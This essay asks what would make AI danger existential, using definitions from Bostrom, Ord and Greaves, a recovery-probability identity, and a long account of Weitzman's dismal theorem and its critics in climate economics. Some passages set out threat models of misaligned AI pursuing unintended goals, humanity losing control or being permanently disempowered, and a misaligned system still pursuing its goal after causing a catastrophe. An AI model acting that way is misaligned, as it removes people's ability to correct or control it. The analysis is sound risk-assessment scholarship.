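# What makes AI danger existential: the premises, and what the climate debate over fat tails shows about them

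## What separates an existential danger from a serious one?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other loss from which humanity could never recover. Candidates include asteroid strikes, nuclear war and new technologies, and artificial intelligence is now among the most discussed. Many people who worry about AI expect it to do serious harm, but fewer argue that the harm would be existential, which takes more evidence to establish.

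The argument that AI is dangerous in the ordinary sense is short. Developers are building systems that can do more with less supervision, and nobody fully controls how those systems behave. No combination of current methods eliminates failures, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that year's international expert review. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, leave people less opportunity to step in before a failure does damage. Companies and governments are using such systems where mistakes have serious consequences, including in infrastructure and defence. Sooner or later, therefore, a failure may do great harm.

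Even if all of this is true, humanity can still recover completely. Similar reasoning about nuclear power would have led people to expect an accident like Chernobyl, and the world recovered from Chernobyl. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for risks that affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Its historical examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. A cyberattack that crippled a nation's financial system, or automation that destabilised whole economies, would be grave, but people would normally still be able to rebuild.

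The cause of the harm also doesn't determine how severe it is. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Grey and Segerie separate misalignment from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and from systemic risk, where AI causes damage by changing economies and institutions, without any single system misbehaving. A misaligned system might only delete a company's records, while a system that does exactly what its user asks could help that person start a pandemic.

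### Where the line falls

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined the term "existential risk". His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. People can recover from an "endurable" risk or find ways of coping with it, whereas a "terminal" one kills them or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom called a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade extremely horrible, but he classed both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

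In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) adjusted the wording to require that extinction be premature, since no species lasts for ever, and that the lost potential be for "desirable" development, a word that brings values into the definition. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes this as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These futures might contain no humans, humans without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

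Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why the line is drawn at recovery rather than at a number of deaths. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a much larger one between the two wars. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so almost all of potential human history depends on whether the last 1% of people survive.

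### Three endpoints

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies these ideas to AI and distinguishes three endpoints, each of which needs its own argument.

Extinction means that no humans are left alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. People live in widely scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked every major institution would not cause extinction unless some further mechanism killed the survivors.

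In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse that lasts for centuries may still end, so long duration alone does not make it unrecoverable. Bostrom thought one might expect survivors to rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, and concluded that anyone who predicts permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not occur. Grey and Segerie, citing earlier work, treat irrecoverable collapse as possible but extremely improbable.

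Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its own future, along with every realistic means of getting it back. This can happen without a disaster coming first, and people may remain numerous, healthy and rich.

People disagree about whether disempowerment counts as an existential danger, partly because they define the term differently. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* found that writers more often use "existential risk" for human extinction alone. The dispute is also about measurement. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios in which people lose control of AI by severity and persistence, from "deviation", through "bounded" loss of control that people can contain at great cost, to a "strict" and permanent form such as extinction. It leaves out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain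 nature". It also uses economic impact as a proxy for severity and persistence, and that measure would barely register the harm if humanity were prosperous but powerless. Definitions of "loss of control" also differ on whether the loss is permanent. Stix and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat it as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report defines it by the lack of a clear way back.

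A deeper disagreement is about values. Two people could agree on every fact about a future in which AI systems make the major decisions and humans live comfortably, and still disagree about whether anything terrible had happened. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that counting disempowerment as existential requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Bostrom similarly found that he could define extinction in purely descriptive terms, but not a "flawed realization" of humanity's potential. Calling extinction a catastrophe is still a value judgement, however. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are also intelligent and sentient.

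It can also be hard to know whether a loss is permanent. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that rests on powerful AI. Only its inner circle knows that nobody can ever remove it, and everyone else reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. If permanence is part of the definition, people outside that circle cannot be sure that an existential catastrophe has happened. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on expected value, the average value of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of losing £100, for example, is an expected loss of £10. Under this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. A takeover that is 95% likely to last for ever would therefore qualify as soon as it happened.

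The case for including disempowerment is stronger, at least for AI. A claim about extinction alone is simpler, but it leaves out disempowerment, which is the conclusion of many of the arguments, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's much-discussed argument about AI systems that seek power. The drawback of including it is that a single figure for "existential risk from AI" may combine a prediction about deaths with a contested judgement about what makes a future worth having.

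### The arithmetic of recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki set out an accounting identity that shows where the extra argument has to go. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints if *C* happens. For short, *Q* is the chance of recovery. Then:

P(existential outcome) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without *C*)

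The first term covers disasters from which humanity does not recover. The second covers existential outcomes that arrive with no such disaster, for example when people hand over decisions little by little until they cannot take them back. The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so it holds whatever one believes about AI. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into it. Some invented ones show how it behaves:

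| Chance of catastrophe | Chance of recovery | Existential outcome without catastrophe | Total existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0% | 2% |
| 20% | 99% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 90% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 99% | 1% | 1.2% |

Suppose two people agree that AI has a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe, but one puts the chance of recovery at 90% and the other at 99%. Both are optimistic about recovery and might never notice that they disagree. Yet the first person's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe without recovery is 2%, ten times the second person's 0.2%. Halving the chance of catastrophe would be a huge achievement for safety work, but it would only halve the existential risk. Evidence that AI could cause a disaster helps us estimate the chance of catastrophe, but the claim that the danger is existential also depends heavily on the chance of recovery.

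The third column matters most to people who are confident about recovery. If there is a 1% chance of an existential outcome without a prior catastrophe, better recovery prospects cut the total risk from 3% to 1.2% but can never take it below 1%. Leaving that chance out means assuming it is zero.

*Q* is also easy to misread. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the chance of recovering from one is 90%, so there is an 18% chance of a recoverable disaster and a 2% chance of permanent loss. Now suppose that a safety measure cuts the chance of a recoverable disaster to 6% and the chance of permanent loss to 1.5%. Existential risk has fallen, but the chance of recovering from a catastrophe has dropped to 80%, because the measure prevents a larger share of the recoverable disasters than of the permanent ones. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against judging a policy by the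 chance of recovery alone.

History is only a limited guide to choosing a value for *Q*. Humanity recovered from the Black Death and two world wars, which suggests a high value. But plague cannot plan, and the world wars ended when one side gave up. A misaligned AI system that had caused a catastrophe might still be running afterwards and still pursuing the goal that led to it.

### Uncertainty about the odds themselves

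The difference between 2% and 0.2% would matter less if existential outcomes were only somewhat worse than other disasters, but by Bostrom's reckoning they are enormously worse. A billion people living on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, comes to about 10^16 lives of normal length. If the recoverable catastrophe in the first row of the table would kill a tenth of the people now alive, around 800 million, an 18% chance of it means an expected loss of 144 million lives. A 2% chance of losing 10^16 future lives means an expected loss of 200 trillion, more than a million times as many. This comparison gives possible future people the same weight as living ones, which many ethical views do not.

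The small term is also the one people know least about, because it is subject to structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model, or which value of a model's basic parameters, describes the world. A gambler with a fair die knows the odds but not which number will come up. If the die may be loaded in some unknown way, the gambler is unsure of the odds too. The economist Martin Weitzman put this distinction at the centre of his work on climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) contrasts "deep structural uncertainty" with random processes whose structure and probabilities people already know.

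Averaging across models does not cancel out structural uncertainty. Suppose somebody is 90% sure that the chance of recovery is 99%, but gives 10% weight to a more pessimistic model in which it is 90%. The chance of failing to recover is then 1.9%, almost double the 1% in the favoured model, and existential risk rises from 0.2% to 0.38%. Bostrom made the same point about risk assessments in general. If an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be far higher, and most of the real risk may come from the possibility of such a mistake.

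### Three premises and a precedent

The argument that AI could cause existential harm, and not only serious harm, depends mainly on three premises. Goal stability is the premise that a misaligned system's goals would stay the same through further training, new situations, copying and self-modification. Capability growth is the premise that AI systems will become more capable faster than people can understand the change and respond to it. Irreversibility is the premise that there would be no realistic way to recover from the damage.

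Climate economists have already argued over a very similar step, which makes their debate a useful comparison. Weitzman's dismal theorem implied that, under certain assumptions, structural uncertainty about extreme outcomes could make the expected value of protecting future consumption grow without limit. His critics worked out which assumptions the result needed and how much of it held without them, and the same can be done for the premises about AI.

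In 2009, Weitzman listed other nightmare scenarios that might deserve the same treatment as climate change, including "runaway computer systems", although he did not feel that any of them was nearly as critical. Wagner and Weitzman (2015), in *How does climate stack up against other worst-case scenarios?*, put the chance of robots taking over the world at "very, very small", a judgement that predates today's AI systems by years. They also noted that, of all the worst cases on their list, only asteroids and climate change had left evidence in the Earth's past of how bad they could get, which is still true.

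## Why did fat tails threaten to dominate the economics of climate change?

Economists usually judge climate policy by cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of cutting emissions now with the damage this would prevent later. In the 2000s, most of their computer models took a central forecast of warming and treated it as certain. A few allowed for uncertainty but left out the extremes. *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes the models' typical recommendation, a "policy ramp" in which governments tighten limits on emissions gradually. Economists who disagreed argued mainly about the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts the later it comes.

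In his more technical paper of the same year, Weitzman argued that a small chance of disaster might matter more than the discount rate. He supported this with a rough estimate of the probability of extreme warming and a theorem about what happens when people estimate the size of a risk from limited evidence.

### How likely is extreme warming?

Assuming that governments would tighten climate policy only gradually, Weitzman estimated about a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over roughly two centuries, and about a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

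Weitzman began with climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays there. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, gives a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C and a best estimate of 3°C, but could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman looked at the 22 studies behind that range. For each one he took the value that climate sensitivity had a 5% chance of exceeding, and the average of these values was 7°C. From a glance at the upper ends of the 22 distributions, he judged the chance of exceeding 10°C to be about 1%. He gave every study equal weight and admitted that a serious analysis would have to combine them more carefully. Some of the distributions stopped at 10°C, which lowered the 7°C average.

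Warming can itself release more greenhouse gas, for example by thawing permafrost that holds carbon and methane. Most climate models of the time left this effect out. Torn and Harte (2006), in *Missing feedbacks, asymmetric uncertainties, and the underestimation of future warming*, estimated it from Antarctic ice, which preserves a record of temperature, carbon dioxide and methane over the past 360,000 years. Their calculation uses a number called the gain, *g*. If each degree of warming causes a further *g* degrees, and those cause more in turn, the total comes to

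warming = 1.2°C / (1 − *g*)

where 1.2°C is the direct effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Torn and Harte found that the release of greenhouse gases adds about 0.067 to the gain.

This makes little difference in the middle of the range. A climate sensitivity of 3°C corresponds to a gain of 0.6, and adding 0.067 raises the warming to 3.6°C. But 7°C becomes 11.5°C, and 10°C becomes 22.6°C, because the gain is then close to 1 and the bottom of the fraction is close to zero. Weitzman rounded these results down to 10°C and 20°C.

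His estimate therefore depends heavily on one small number. Torn and Harte also calculated a gain of 0.042, using local Antarctic temperatures instead of temperatures for the whole Southern Hemisphere. With that figure, 7°C would become only 9.3°C, and 10°C would become 15.4°C. The existence of a long upper tail is more certain than these numbers. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, argued that such a tail is inevitable given the nature of the climate system. Even symmetrical uncertainty about the gain produces uncertainty about warming that is skewed toward high values.

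Warming of 10°C or more would be far outside human experience. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, cites an estimate that with 11°C to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure to the heat would kill a person. He thought warming of 10°C would be an extreme threat to civilisation, though it would not necessarily end the human species.

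### Fat tails and thin tails

The tail of a probability distribution covers its extreme outcomes. A distribution is thin-tailed if probabilities fall exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme, as in the normal distribution (the bell curve), and fat-tailed if they fall more slowly than that. The standard example of a fat-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law, where doubling the size of an outcome always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same number.

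Weitzman compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity. He set both to give a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, so they match in the ordinary range.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat tail (Pareto) | Thin tail (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

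With the fat tail, the probability falls by a factor of about eight between 3°C and 6°C, and by about eight again between 6°C and 12°C. With the thin tail of a normal distribution, it falls by a factor of 25 over the first doubling and more than 60 million over the second. An economist who chose the normal distribution for convenience would have all but ruled out 10°C without any evidence about it.

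Nordhaus, who built DICE, the best-known model of the climate and the economy, pointed out that "fat tail" has no generally accepted definition. Under one definition, only power laws have fat tails. Weitzman's definition is wider and also includes, for example, the lognormal distribution.

### How much a disaster would matter

A fat tail of temperatures makes disasters important in a cost-benefit analysis only if the damage at those temperatures is also severe. Weitzman extended the damage formula in DICE to 10°C of warming and got a loss of only 19% of world output. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave output at 44 times today's level instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to cutting annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. He noted that the formula was meant only for low temperatures.

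His theorem does not depend on any particular damage formula. It works directly with *C*, the consumption that people have left in the future after climate damage. The model has only two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1, so a *C* of 0.5 means that consumption has halved. Weitzman gave people a standard utility function, a formula for how much good their consumption does them:

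U(*C*) = *C*^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Here η (eta) is relative risk aversion, which measures how steeply the value of an extra unit of consumption rises as consumption falls. Under this formula, an extra unit is worth *C*^(−η), and η is the same at every level of consumption. Weitzman thought 2 was a plausible value for η. An extra unit is then worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people with only 1% of today's consumption left.

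He then asked how much present consumption people should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. If they knew *C*, the answer would be β*C*^(−η), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller the more they discount the future simply for being later. Since they do not know *C*, they have to average over all its possible values. With *Y* for the natural logarithm of *C*, the average is

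E[*M*] = β E[*e*^(−η*Y*)]

where E means "expected value" and *M* is the discount factor. Mathematicians call an average of this form the moment-generating function of *Y*, and Weitzman's formal definition of a fat tail is one that makes this function infinite. Using logarithms shows why ruin weighs so heavily. Every time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level, *Y* falls by only 2.3, but with η = 2 the value of an extra unit rises a hundredfold.

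Suppose that *Y* follows a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation *s*, which measures its spread. If people know both numbers, the average is finite:

E[*M*] = β exp(−ημ + ½η²*s*²)

Thousands of economics papers and books rely on formulas like this one. But the answer is very sensitive to *s*. In an invented example, μ is 2, so consumption typically grows about sevenfold, while η is 2 and β is 1. A guaranteed extra unit in the future is then worth 0.14 units today if *s* is 1, 55 units if *s* is 2, and 1.2 million units if *s* is 3.

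### When nobody knows the spread

In practice people have to estimate *s*, which Weitzman loosely compared to climate sensitivity because both multiply a shock by an uncertain amount. In his model, people estimate it using Bayesian statistics. They start with a "prior", a set of weights on the possible values, and update it as evidence comes in.

Weitzman chose a prior that gives each value of *s* a weight proportional to *s*^(−*k*). The number *k* stands for the strength of prior knowledge, and a larger *k* puts less weight on large spreads. The advantage of this form is that people's decisions do not depend on the units they measure in. People then observe *n* values of *Y*, which he likened to the findings of *n* scientific or economic studies.

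To predict *Y* after seeing this evidence, they average the normal distributions for all possible values of *s*, using the updated weights. The result is a Student-t distribution, whose density is proportional to

[1 + (*y* − μ)² / (*n*ν)]^(−(*n* + *k*)/2)

where ν is the variance of the observed values. Near the centre, and with plenty of evidence, it looks almost exactly like a normal distribution. Far from the centre it falls as a power law of order *n* + *k*. As *y* heads towards ruin, its probability shrinks only like a power of *y*, while the value of an extra unit, *e*^(−η*y*), grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the expected discount factor is infinite.

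A simpler case shows why averaging over distributions fattens the tail. Suppose somebody is 90% sure that *s* is 1 but gives 10% weight to its being 3. If *s* is 1, the chance that *Y* is at least 6 below its average is about one in a billion. If *s* is 3, the chance is 2.3%. Weighting these chances by the probability of each value gives 0.23%, more than two million times the chance if *s* is 1. Almost all the probability of disaster comes from the value of *s* that the person thinks is unlikely.

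With only two possible spreads, the expected discount factor would still be finite. It becomes infinite because Weitzman's prior allows every spread, however large, and the weights fall too slowly to offset the growth in the discount factor. In the invented case above, raising *s* from 3 to 4 multiplies the discount factor by 1.2 million. If *n* + *k* is 20, the same step divides the weight by at most about 300.

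More evidence moves this problem to larger values of *s* but cannot remove it. If *n* + *k* is 100, the weights at first fall faster than the discount factor rises. But raising *s* from 4 to 8 divides the weight by at most about 10^30 and multiplies the discount factor by about 5 × 10^41. People would need infinitely many observations to learn *s* exactly and return to the finite formula. Extreme events are rare by definition, so most evidence is about ordinary ones. People can therefore learn a great deal about the middle of the distribution and still depend on their prior beliefs for the tail.

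The problem can also arise without a normal distribution. Weitzman wrote *Y* as μ + *sZ*, where *Z* can be almost any random shock with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Even if *Z* never exceeds a fixed size, *sZ* can be arbitrarily large if *s* has no upper limit.

Others had found parts of this result earlier. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that under constant relative risk aversion, changes in the distributions or in prior information can determine whether expected utility exists. Weitzman credits Geweke with the example in which a normal distribution turns into a Student-t and the average becomes infinite. He also credits Michael Schwarz, who proved more generally in his 1999 Stanford doctoral dissertation that an unknown spread produces power-law tails of order *n* + *k*. Weitzman published only a sketch of his own proof and said a rigorous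 one could build on Schwarz's result.

### A floor under consumption

An infinite answer is no use for setting policy, so Weitzman set a lower limit on consumption and called it *D*, for "death". He based this limit on the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

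Weitzman extended this idea to something like the value of a statistical civilisation, λ (lambda). It measures how much consumption people would trade for a small change in the risk of civilisation ending, per person and as a multiple of present consumption. He set the utility of death at zero and worked out how much extra consumption would compensate people for a tiny increase in the risk. For any η above 1, this gives

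*D*(λ) = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

The more people value survival, the further utility has to fall between their present life and death, and the closer the floor on consumption is to zero.

With η = 2, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + λ). Rough estimates put the value of a statistical life at around 100 times a person's annual consumption. Setting λ at 100 gives a floor of 1/101, or about 1% of present consumption. Weitzman presumed that a civilisation would be worth much more, and also tried a λ of 1,000, which lowers the floor to about 0.1%. At that floor, an extra unit of consumption is worth about a million times as much as it is today, compared with about 10,000 times when λ is 100.

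The dismal theorem describes what happens as λ rises. It says that for any given *n* and *k*,

lim (λ → ∞) E[*M* | λ] = +∞

where E[*M* | λ] is the expected discount factor with the floor in place. For any particular λ the answer is finite. But however much evidence and prior knowledge people have, the amount they should give up for a guaranteed extra unit in the future grows without limit as they value civilisation's survival more highly. The exact utility function is not essential, as long as relative risk aversion always stays above some positive number. Weitzman acknowledged that the limit would be finite under a prior that ruled out large spreads strongly enough, and critics went on to challenge this assumption and others.

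The floor on consumption explains why λ has so much influence. Lowering the floor from 1% of present consumption to 0.1% moves *Y* at the floor from −4.6 to −6.9, a drop 1.5 times as large. If the chance of reaching the floor falls with the fourth power of that drop, it falls about fivefold, but the value of an extra unit of consumption at the floor rises a hundredfold.

### What Weitzman made of the infinity

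In 2011 Weitzman called the infinity a "side show", and he did not think society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. Capping the damage, cutting off the tail or changing the utility function removes the infinity. The result is still a large number that depends on exactly where the cap or cut is, and economists have hardly any evidence for deciding where to put it.

One of his examples makes this concrete. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life, with η = 2 and λ = 1,000. People should then be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it, before any discounting. With η = 2, the share works out as *q*λ / (1 + *q*λ), where *q* is the probability of the catastrophe, so it is easy to see what other values would imply:

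| Value of civilisation (λ) | 0.05% chance of catastrophe | 0.5% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

Weitzman thought that people could at best know λ to within about a factor of ten. If they are wrong by a factor of ten about both λ and the probability, the true answer to his example could be anywhere from 5% of consumption to almost 100%. Ordinary cost-benefit analyses also contain guesses, but those guesses seldom change the answer this much.

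Weitzman later tried a cruder calculation. If greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, his fat-tailed distribution gave about a 1-in-20 chance of at least 10°C of warming. He treated warming that large as the death of humanity and valued each life at 200 years of income, so avoiding the risk would be worth ten years of income per person. He said the calculation had serious flaws. The event would be centuries away, which should lower the figure, but the death of humanity is worse than the death of one person, which should raise it.

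The problem also affects computer simulations. Economists often run a model thousands of times with random inputs and average the results. If most of the expected loss comes from an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance, 10,000 runs will miss it 99% of the time, and the average will understate the expected loss. Weitzman wanted modellers to sample disasters deliberately, including losses of 99% of consumption or more.

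Weitzman argued that a policymaker who thinks a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one are equally likely to be right should lean towards the fat-tailed model, because wrongly ignoring a possible catastrophe would do so much more harm than preparing for one that never comes. He compared this to a homeowner whose advisers disagree about fire insurance and who would be unwise to decide by tossing a coin.

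The theorem matters only where potential losses are practically unlimited. If a risk threatens one small part of what society owns, the losses are capped and the tail matters much less. Even for global disasters, Weitzman wanted to judge case by case how much people already knew. Astronomers have plenty of data on asteroids' orbits and past collisions, so *n* is high. Weitzman thought *k* was fairly high for genetically modified crops, because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes and few compete well in the wild. He thought both numbers were low for climate change, since greenhouse gases had perhaps never before risen so much so quickly.

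## Which assumptions did that result depend on?

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used earthquakes to illustrate the problem. Suppose a government plans for the worst earthquake in a century and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. It then repeats the analysis for rarer and larger earthquakes. If the safe distance settles at, say, 150 metres, the tail matters but there is still a best policy. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy. Nordhaus called this "strong tail dominance", and the dismal theorem is an example of it. He and other critics mostly accepted Weitzman's mathematics, but asked which assumptions produce strong tail dominance and whether they hold for climate change.

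### How quickly ruin becomes unlikely

Nordhaus started with a simpler model. Near zero, the probability density of consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, so a larger *k* makes ruin less likely. (This is not the *k* in Weitzman's prior.) Utility has the same form as before, with α instead of η for relative risk aversion. When α is above 1, probability times utility is proportional to −*c*^(*k* + 1 − α). Adding this up all the way down to zero gives a finite total only if

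*k* − α + 2 > 0

If α and *k* are both 2, the left side is 2 and expected utility is finite. Probability times utility is then proportional to −*c*, so the worst outcomes add almost nothing. If α is 3.5 and *k* is 1, the left side is −0.5. The total loss then grows without limit, rising about tenfold each time the analysis extends to outcomes a hundred times closer to zero. The tail is fat in both cases, but the loss is infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

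Weitzman's theorem has no such threshold because his power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. With *k* = 2 in Nordhaus's model, consumption is a thousand times less likely to fall below 0.1% of today's level than below 1%. With a tail like Weitzman's, it may be only about five times less likely. Nordhaus saw little reason to think Weitzman had picked the right distribution.

That distribution came from Weitzman's prior, which allowed the unknown spread *s* to be arbitrarily large. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, pointed out that another standard way of representing ignorance, the principle of maximum entropy, gives an exponential prior and a thinner tail. With a normal distribution in Weitzman's model, the expected discount factor would still be infinite under this prior, because the discount factor grows with the exponential of *s*² while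 the prior shrinks only with the exponential of *s*. A firm upper limit on *s* would make it finite.

Nordhaus looked for such a limit in 400,000 years of data from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica. Temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together, partly because each raises the other. A simple regression attributes the whole relationship to the warming effect of carbon dioxide, so it should overstate climate sensitivity. After adjusting for stronger warming near the poles, Nordhaus got 10.8°C, and he suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12°C.

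In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman had already replied to an earlier version of these arguments. He wrote that even if warming has a ceiling, only something like the value of civilisation limits the harm. He also quoted a commentary in *Science* that said a world 4°C warmer would differ so much from today's, and even more from the last ice age, that it is hard to say where warming would stop. That difference is a good reason to be wary of a limit based on ice ages.

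The two also disagreed about how Weitzman had combined the 22 studies of climate sensitivity. Nordhaus objected that averaging their upper limits throws away information. If one study has 10 measurements and another has 10,000, pooling them gives an estimate about as precise as the larger study's, while averaging the two limits gives a margin of error more than fifteen times too wide. Weitzman conceded the point in principle, but he thought most of the studies were different models rather than repeated measurements of the same thing. Even if the correction cut his estimated probability from 5% to 2%, he would still find it disturbing.

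Nordhaus then examined how often economies have collapsed. He used data on output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and measured declines over ten-year periods. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. He fitted a power law to these declines and got an exponent of about 4.2, or 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He took 3 as a representative value and concluded that the dismal theorem would hold only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

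This evidence is weaker than it looks. An exponent of 3 for the chance of falling below a given level corresponds to *k* = 2. Expected utility then becomes infinite when α reaches 4, but Weitzman's theorem is about the value of an extra unit of consumption, which becomes infinite when α reaches 3. For the deepest declines that threshold would be about 2.4, not far above the 2 that Weitzman considered plausible. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia, which could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. Neither would be possible if the whole world collapsed.

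### Looking for fat tails in climate models

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, put the dispute to a statistical test using the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They ran DICE and two other models, PAGE and FUND, 100,000 times each with randomly chosen inputs. They then estimated the tail index, which measures how quickly results become rarer as they get larger. If the index is below 2, the variance is infinite. If it is below 1, there is no finite average, as the dismal theorem implies.

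The table gives their estimates for a relative risk aversion of 1. The columns show how much less a benefit counts for each year people wait for it.

| Model | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

Only FUND's results support the theorem, and only at low discount rates. Anthoff and Tol attributed the difference between FUND and DICE to how the models treat damage. DICE subtracts a share of consumption, which always leaves some, whereas FUND subtracts an amount that can use up all of it. PAGE also subtracts an amount, but its inputs come from distributions with fixed upper limits, so its thin tail largely reflects its designers' choice of distributions.

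Anthoff and Tol also analysed 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. The tail index was between 1.1 and 1.2, depending on how they weighted the papers. The margin of error included values below 1, where the average is infinite, so they could not reject the dismal theorem. No finite set of results can prove that an average is infinite, but the test shows that respectable models give different results for the tail.

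### What better climate science changed

Estimates of climate sensitivity have narrowed since this debate began. The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report* (2021) kept the best estimate of 3°C but tightened the likely range from 2–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Its "very likely" range of 2–5°C leaves roughly a 5% chance of more than 5°C, whereas in 2009 Weitzman had put a 5% chance on more than 7°C. The IPCC narrowed the range by combining evidence from physical processes, recorded warming and ancient climates, which is close to the pooling Nordhaus had wanted.

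The table below gives a rough calculation of how this changes Weitzman's figures. It refits his fat-tailed and thin-tailed curves so that each gives a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C, then makes the same allowance he did for greenhouse gases that warming releases.

| Eventual warming | Weitzman's 2009 estimate | Fat tail, 2021 range | Thin tail, 2021 range |
|---|---|---|---|
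| More than 10°C | 5% | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| More than 20°C | 1% | 0.3% | 6 in 100 million |

Even with a fat tail, the chances of extreme warming are about a third of what Weitzman estimated. The two curves match over the ordinary range, but their probabilities of exceeding 20°C now differ by a factor of about 50,000. Better evidence about the middle of the distribution has lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming without settling which kind of tail is right.

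More recent research has not clearly lowered the upper end of the range for climate sensitivity. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (Myhre et al., 2025) found that models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C could not reproduce satellite measurements, which is evidence against low values. *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (Hansen et al., 2025) put sensitivity at about 4.5°C, well above the IPCC's best estimate.

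Millner gave a separate reason to doubt that warming has a fat tail by any particular date. A more sensitive climate takes longer to warm fully, and the delay grows roughly as the square of the sensitivity. In his simple model, this limits how much warming can happen by a given year, even if sensitivity itself has no upper bound. But the limit rises over time, and people could lose everything at some temperature below it. Millner complained that the usual damage formulas leave people something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

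### A theorem without a policy

The dismal theorem puts a value on one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption. Nordhaus pointed out that it contains no policies to choose between. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, and Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, argued that an infinite value for the first unit does not justify unlimited spending.

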